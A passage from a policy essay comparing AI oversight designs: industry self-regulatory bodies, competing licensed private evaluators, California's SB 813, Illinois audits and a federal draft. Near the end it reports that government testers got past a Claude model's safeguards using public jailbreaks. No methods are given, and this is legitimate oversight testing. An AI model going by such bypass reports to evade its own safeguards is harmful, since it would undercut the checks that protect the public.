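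Thomas replies that a small membership also makes supervision easier, since everyone would be watching a dozen AI developers, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. This is a good answer to the danger of overlooking a company, but the Nasdaq dealers show that a regulator can also overlook a practice that most of its members profit from. If every frontier developer wanted to weaken the same expensive test, their rivalry would not stop them, and the independent governors and the agency would have to resist all of them at once.

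Smaller companies fear that the largest would write rules that only the largest could afford to follow. Thomas thinks this is less of a problem in AI than among small brokers, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little. This is fairly convincing as long as the rules apply only to the most expensive models. If cheaper methods let small companies build models with dangerous abilities, the agency would have to regulate them too, and testing that cost Google almost nothing might take a large share of a startup's budget. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who supports an AI SRO, proposes in the Washington Examiner that the system expire after five years unless Congress renews it. He wants lawmakers to check by then that it has not become "a cartel for the largest labs".

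Another question is which harms the companies would choose to address. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticizes Google for helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google's paper covers jobs, children and privacy, but it leaves them to separate laws and confines the FARO to threats to national security and public safety. There is good reason for a narrow list, since it protects developers from officials with political motives, but Congress should write it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, a Roosevelt Institute article, Graham Steele (2026) similarly accepts a narrow role for SROs, but not as a replacement for public oversight.

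### Missing legal authority

Bessent's choice of the SEC would not avoid the need for a new law. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to SROs, but Congress has created similar arrangements for the power grid, futures trading and horse racing. The SEC's authority also concerns the securities business. It can regulate what OpenAI tells investors if OpenAI sells shares to the public, but it can't decide whether OpenAI may release a model. An executive order could set up a voluntary body, but it could not give the SEC that power.

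Thomas agrees that legislation is essential but suggests a way to begin without it. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed CAISI-approved standards. This would get testing started, but it would rely on the government's power as a customer, which Hegseth used against Anthropic. Developers would be accepting that power before a statute provided the safeguards meant to make it tolerable, which are protection for the board and limits on what CAISI could demand.

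Even a new statute might not overcome the objection about appointments that Morgan raised for the Washington Legal Foundation. "The presidency can't be privatized," he writes, and a higher court could still agree with him. Congress could answer the objection by having the head of the supervising agency appoint the SRO's governors and senior staff. But the president could then probably control them too, as with the PCAOB, and the board would lose the independence that Thomas created it to provide. If Morgan is right about the Constitution, an SRO with serious powers can't be both lawful and independent of the president.

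The Cato Institute objects mainly to giving one organization so many jobs. An AI SRO might write standards, inspect companies, judge disputes and block releases, and a single decision could cost a developer billions of dollars. The more power it had, the more federal supervision the courts would require, and the extra approvals and appeals would take away the speed that was supposed to justify it. Cato would instead charter several "mini-FINRAs". One for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and another for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services, while CAISI set minimum standards for all of them. Private experts would do the testing, but either only a government agency could punish a company or keep its model off the market, or the private body's decision to do so would take effect only after a prompt review.

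Splitting the work would make it harder for one official to control all of it, and Cato is right that designing a test requires less government involvement than banning a product. The plan suits specialized models best. A frontier model can write malicious code and answer questions about viruses, so its developer would have to satisfy several bodies and several agencies, any of which might delay the model. Cato also leaves the power to block a model with the government. That would make it clear whom to sue, but it would not satisfy people who support an SRO to keep that power away from officials.

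### Secrets and unreliable tests

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider a FINRA-style body reasonable but think its supporters have neglected the practical details. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the NSA, and Elham Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They note that inspecting a broker has never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would hold many such secrets, making it one of the most attractive targets in the world for foreign spies. It could also become an unofficial branch of the intelligence services without being subject to the same legal controls.

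The proposals would let a small group of intelligence officials share information about threats but not write the tests. The regulator would publish a general rating, give detailed findings to the developer, and classify only the most dangerous details. The proposals call for setting these categories before the first secret finding, because officials tend to expand secrecy when nobody has defined its limits. A company could also use the published rating in court to show that the testers had passed its model, even if the evidence was secret.

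Access is another weak point, because developers now decide what outside testers may see, one release at a time and usually under a non-disclosure agreement. Nguyen and colleagues would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models that companies use only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. Thomas's compulsory examinations would solve this more directly, but Congress would have to act first.

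Testing may be the hardest problem. Models soon reach the top scores on a benchmark, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a company may change a model after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a developer's processes, monitoring continuously, and treating early test results as provisional. This fits what engineers can prove at present, but it weakens the case for Hassabis's proposal to make passing compulsory, because a regulator that calls its results provisional will struggle to defend a ban based on them. The regulator could still refuse a model whose safeguards its testers had broken, since that is evidence of a definite failure.

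Nguyen and colleagues also worry that industry funding would create a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own products, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. They didn't think a majority of public governors would be enough to address that kind of conflict, so they would divide the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the safety standards. Developers could fund shared testing tools, and independent institutions with experience in national security or civil rights would carry out the evaluations.

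## Private evaluators licensed by the government

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield want several private regulators to compete for AI developers' business, whereas an industry body like the one Thomas proposes would have a monopoly. They first proposed this "regulatory market" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They argue that officials can't write technical rules fast enough, and that AI companies have the engineers but weren't elected to decide how much risk other people should bear. In a regulatory market, the government, which answers to voters, therefore decides what result it wants, and the private regulators work out how to achieve it.

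### From the target to the licence

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, apply the idea to the danger that someone will use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. It would work roughly like this:

1. The government sets the target. At first this might be a general principle, such as "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists produce any toxin on an official list. A group of experts decides what the principle means in practice and may later add numerical limits.
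2. Testing organizations apply for licences, and the experts examine their methods.
3. By a fixed date, every frontier developer must hire one of the licensed organizations and pay its fees. The developer can switch to another later.
4. The private regulator tests the developer's models. It can demand changes, impose fines and withdraw permission to operate.
5. Officials audit the private regulators, and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that gets poor results.

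An SRO writes one set of rules for everybody. A developer that finds its tests slow or pointless can appeal but can't leave. In a regulatory market, the developer can hire another regulator, so one that invents a faster test should win customers. But developers can just as easily switch regulators to avoid strict tests.

Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because all of them would have to meet the government's target. That works if officials can measure the results. They can count accidents involving self-driving cars, but catastrophes are too rare to count. Suppose the clients of a careful regulator would cause one every 100 years on average, and those of a careless regulator one every 20 years. The chance that the careless regulator gets through its first three years without a catastrophe is

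(1 − 1/20)³ ≈ 86%.

Officials would instead have to judge the private regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise that the government is assumed to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own technical experts.

Governments already use similar arrangements in other fields. In England and Wales, a public board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, of which Clark and Hadfield counted nine. Medical device makers can hire a single private auditor whose report satisfies regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Officials check the auditors by watching some of them at work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. But these auditors compare a company's procedures with a published quality standard, which is much easier than testing whether someone can trick a model into attacking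 a hospital.

### California, Illinois and Congress

The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version of this idea under the name "independent verification organizations". Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* recommends compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and a voluntary system for ordinary injuries and property damage. It also concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better, which is awkward for Hadfield and Clark because their own example is a catastrophic risk.

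Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for approving evaluators and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire an evaluator. An earlier version, described in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a commission to write safety standards for AI models. Legislators dropped the commission, and applicants will propose their own benchmarks. California has therefore adopted licensed evaluators without the public target that was supposed to make them accountable. On the same day, Newsom signed a companion law that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

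From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has such a rule. The auditor must describe any serious departure from the law, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, which developers write themselves. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its framework without assessing whether the framework was any good.

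In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law that comes closest to a regulatory market. Large developers would have to hire evaluators licensed by CAISI to assess whether the developers were reducing catastrophic risks to an acceptable level (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026). An evaluator that found an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

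| Version | Must developers take part? | Who approves the evaluators? | What can follow a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Yes | The government | The private regulator can fine or stop the developer |
| Federal draft | Yes, twice a year | CAISI | Attorneys general can go to court |
| Illinois | Yes, once a year from 2028 | The developer, within legal limits | State officials see the report and the public sees a summary |
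| California | No | A state agency | A court may consider the audit if somebody sues |

The federal draft probably has the best chance of surviving a challenge under the private nondelegation doctrine, because its evaluators would report problems but leave punishment to public officials and judges. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose fines themselves.

### Certification as a shield

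SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed in March 2025 that developers who voluntarily obtained certification from a private body should get legal protection. A developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) called it "civil immunity". Under a later, weaker version, a court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

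The differences between the versions could decide a case. Suppose criminals use a certified model to shut down a hospital, and emails show that the developer's managers knew about the jailbreak. Under the first version, the hospital would probably have lost a lawsuit against the developer. Under the second, it could have used the emails to win. Under the final law, a court can weigh the emails against the audit.

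The exchange is defensible because few companies will volunteer for an expensive inspection without some reward. But the hospital never agreed to the exchange, and it would lose its right to compensation because of a mistake by a private body, possibly one paid by the developer. The developer would also have less reason to fix a danger that its evaluator had missed. Under a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, American law protects the makers of some high-risk medical devices from many lawsuits, but only after the FDA itself has reviewed the device.

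The federal draft would instead protect the evaluators from liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Without that protection, evaluators might refuse to examine a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But with it, a careless evaluator would have little to fear except losing its licence, so CAISI would have to be willing to revoke licences.

### Which tests belong to the state

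Governments could also run the tests themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the audits in nine high-risk fields, mostly in the United States, including aircraft, medical software, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It divides each audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and records whether a public or a private body did each part.

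They then rated each field on what they call criticality, which combines four things:

- how uncertain the risks are;
- how badly an accident could hurt outsiders;
- how hard it is to verify a company's claims;
- how sensitive the information is.

Public bodies did more of the auditing in highly critical fields and in industries with only a few large companies. Private auditors did most of it where the risks were lower and there were many products to check, as with radio devices. These comparisons rely on rough measures, such as the security classification of the documents an auditor needs.

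Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the most dangerous AI tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings or to secret information. Private evaluators, under public oversight, could audit a company's management and security and run tests that require only an ordinary customer's access. In a large jurisdiction such as the United States, the public bodies might need hundreds of employees to do their part.

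Stein and colleagues looked at only nine cases and did not measure whether the audits prevented harm, so their study shows how governments divide the work, but not necessarily how they should. In aviation, for example, they describe public bodies as heavily involved in every part of an aircraft audit, but Clark and Hadfield point out that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A government audit in 2015 had found that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 company staff working on the agency's behalf, had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. Even so, the study's recommendation for AI is sensible, because the most dangerous tests involve secrets that a government would hesitate to share with a private company.

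### Shopping for a good grade

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Around the same time, the SEC started using ratings from a few approved agencies in its rules. Many banks and pension funds could buy only highly rated investments, so a borrower needed a good rating to borrow from them. A bank selling investments backed by risky mortgages could ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the one that offered the highest. In 2008 the agencies abruptly downgraded whole classes of these investments.

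The government had made credit ratings necessary without checking that they were accurate. The SEC protected approved agencies from some lawsuits, and in 2006 Congress forbade it to regulate their methods. Hadfield and Clark, by contrast, want officials to audit private regulators' results. They also warn that competition can make matters worse when oversight is weak. After Standard & Poor's damaged its reputation with rating errors, it gave more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

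AI evaluators might face even more pressure to please their clients. If three evaluators share six frontier developers equally, each has two clients, and losing one would halve its income. Hadfield and Clark admit that a market with very few developers may not support real competition.

SB 813 lets an evaluator charge the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That rules out an obvious bribe, but an evaluator that wants the company to hire it again still has a reason to be lenient.

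A stronger remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Anthropic's framework suggests pooled funding for AI evaluators, which would copy part of this design. Adding random assignment would remove the competition for customers that is meant to encourage better tests, but that loss is probably acceptable for catastrophic risks.

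The government could still reward good work in other ways. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to compare two kinds of payment. When evaluators in the model receive a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch, developers learn to behave whenever evaluators are watching closely. The evaluators then earn little and stop investing in better tests. It works better to pay evaluators regularly and withhold the money if they miss a danger they should have found. However, a public body would need to repeat some of the tests to discover what the evaluators missed.

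### Too few evaluators

California's main business associations wrote in a letter opposing the registry bill that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in delaying compulsory audits, but they were right that there are no settled standards and few organizations with the necessary skills. Hadfield and Clark name two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, that already test models for developers. Fortune reported that in January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded another nonprofit, AVERI, to campaign for outside audits. Hadfield and Clark expect a legal requirement to attract investors and engineers. It probably would, but many of those engineers would come from the companies they would test, and some would hope to go back.

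A shortage of evaluators also makes it hard to punish a bad one. Clark and Hadfield note that regulators found it difficult to act against the rating agencies because so many financial rules relied on them. Accounting had a similar problem after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving only four very large firms. When prosecutors caught one of the four, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they settled in 2005 without a conviction, reportedly in part because they feared reducing the number to three. If only two organizations could test a frontier model for hacking, CAISI would hesitate to revoke either licence. Limits on market share would help, as would a public laboratory that could take over a disgraced evaluator's work.

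### Secrets and pressure from the licensor

Some tests require information that private evaluators can't normally see. To find out whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, a tester may need to know at which step most amateurs fail, and a government would not want to publish that. A few employees of each evaluator could get security clearances, but officials could revoke them, just as they could revoke those of an SRO's testers. Stein and colleagues suggest having a public body run the classified tests instead. This would protect the secrets better, but it would exclude private evaluators from some of the decisions where an independent opinion would be most valuable.

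The agency that licenses evaluators can also put pressure on them. For example, a CAISI official could call an evaluator whose licence is due for renewal and say that the administration is worried about a certain developer. The developer may never hear about the call and would see only a report from a supposedly independent organization, so this pressure could be harder to detect than direct pressure from a regulator.

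Long licences, published criteria and an appeal to a court before any suspension would give an evaluator some protection. The grounds for suspension in SB 813 include conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity, but also conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an evaluator's integrity or competence, which an unfriendly official could interpret very broadly.

Evaluators would be safer if several governments licensed them. Clark and Hadfield argue that this would guard against capture by industry, since a company may win over one government but is unlikely to win over five or six. It would also guard against political pressure. An evaluator with licences from California, Illinois and Britain could survive losing its federal one, but only if developers could still use its reports. If federal law made CAISI's licence compulsory, the other licences would protect the evaluator much less.

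Private evaluators could reduce the government's privileged access. Clark and Hadfield argue that companies may be more willing to share data with a private regulator under contract than with officials who might misuse it. The federal draft keeps only part of this advantage, because CAISI would still receive the audit results, though not necessarily the model.

### Testing the hacking model

Under the federal draft, the company whose model can break into banks and hospitals would choose an evaluator from CAISI's list. If that evaluator gets past the safeguards in two days, the company might dismiss it and hire another. To prevent this, the law could require the first evaluator to send its findings to CAISI and to its replacement, and require the company to give a reason for any change.

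If the company wanted to launch anyway, the evaluator would alert the attorneys general, and a judge could order the company to wait or to sell only to security teams it had checked. A president who disliked the company could not block the model this way without persuading the court. If the US attorney general was too friendly with the company to act, a state could go to court instead. But the draft relies on regular assessments and does not require a permit before each launch, so criminals might already be using the model when the case began. In Illinois, an audit might come months after the launch, and in California the company could decline to hire an evaluator.

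A public tester would not have to worry about losing clients. The United States and Britain both announced testing institutes in November 2023. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute. Both test frontier models before release with the developers' agreement, but neither can forbid a launch. In the autumn of 2024, for example, they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public, and Anthropic released the model. The release may have been reasonable, because the weakness was common at the time.

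CAISI could test the hacking model using classified knowledge of how foreign spies attack power grids, so its tests might well be better than a private evaluator's. But the intelligence agency that wants the model could more easily ask another part of the government for access than ask a private evaluator bound by contract to the company. CAISI's staff also work for a president who can replace their director, while the government can pressure a private evaluator only through its licence. British testers depend on neither the president nor the company's fees, though their government may not want a dispute with the US government over an American product.

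Congress could require both a government test and a private test of the most dangerous models, and have both testers publish their conclusions. If CAISI called the hacking model too dangerous to sell while a private evaluator found its safeguards adequate, a judge could ask each to explain the difference. The judge should not automatically believe the private evaluator, especially if the company had chosen it. But officials who wanted to block the model for political reasons would have to defend their finding against experts who had tested the same model.
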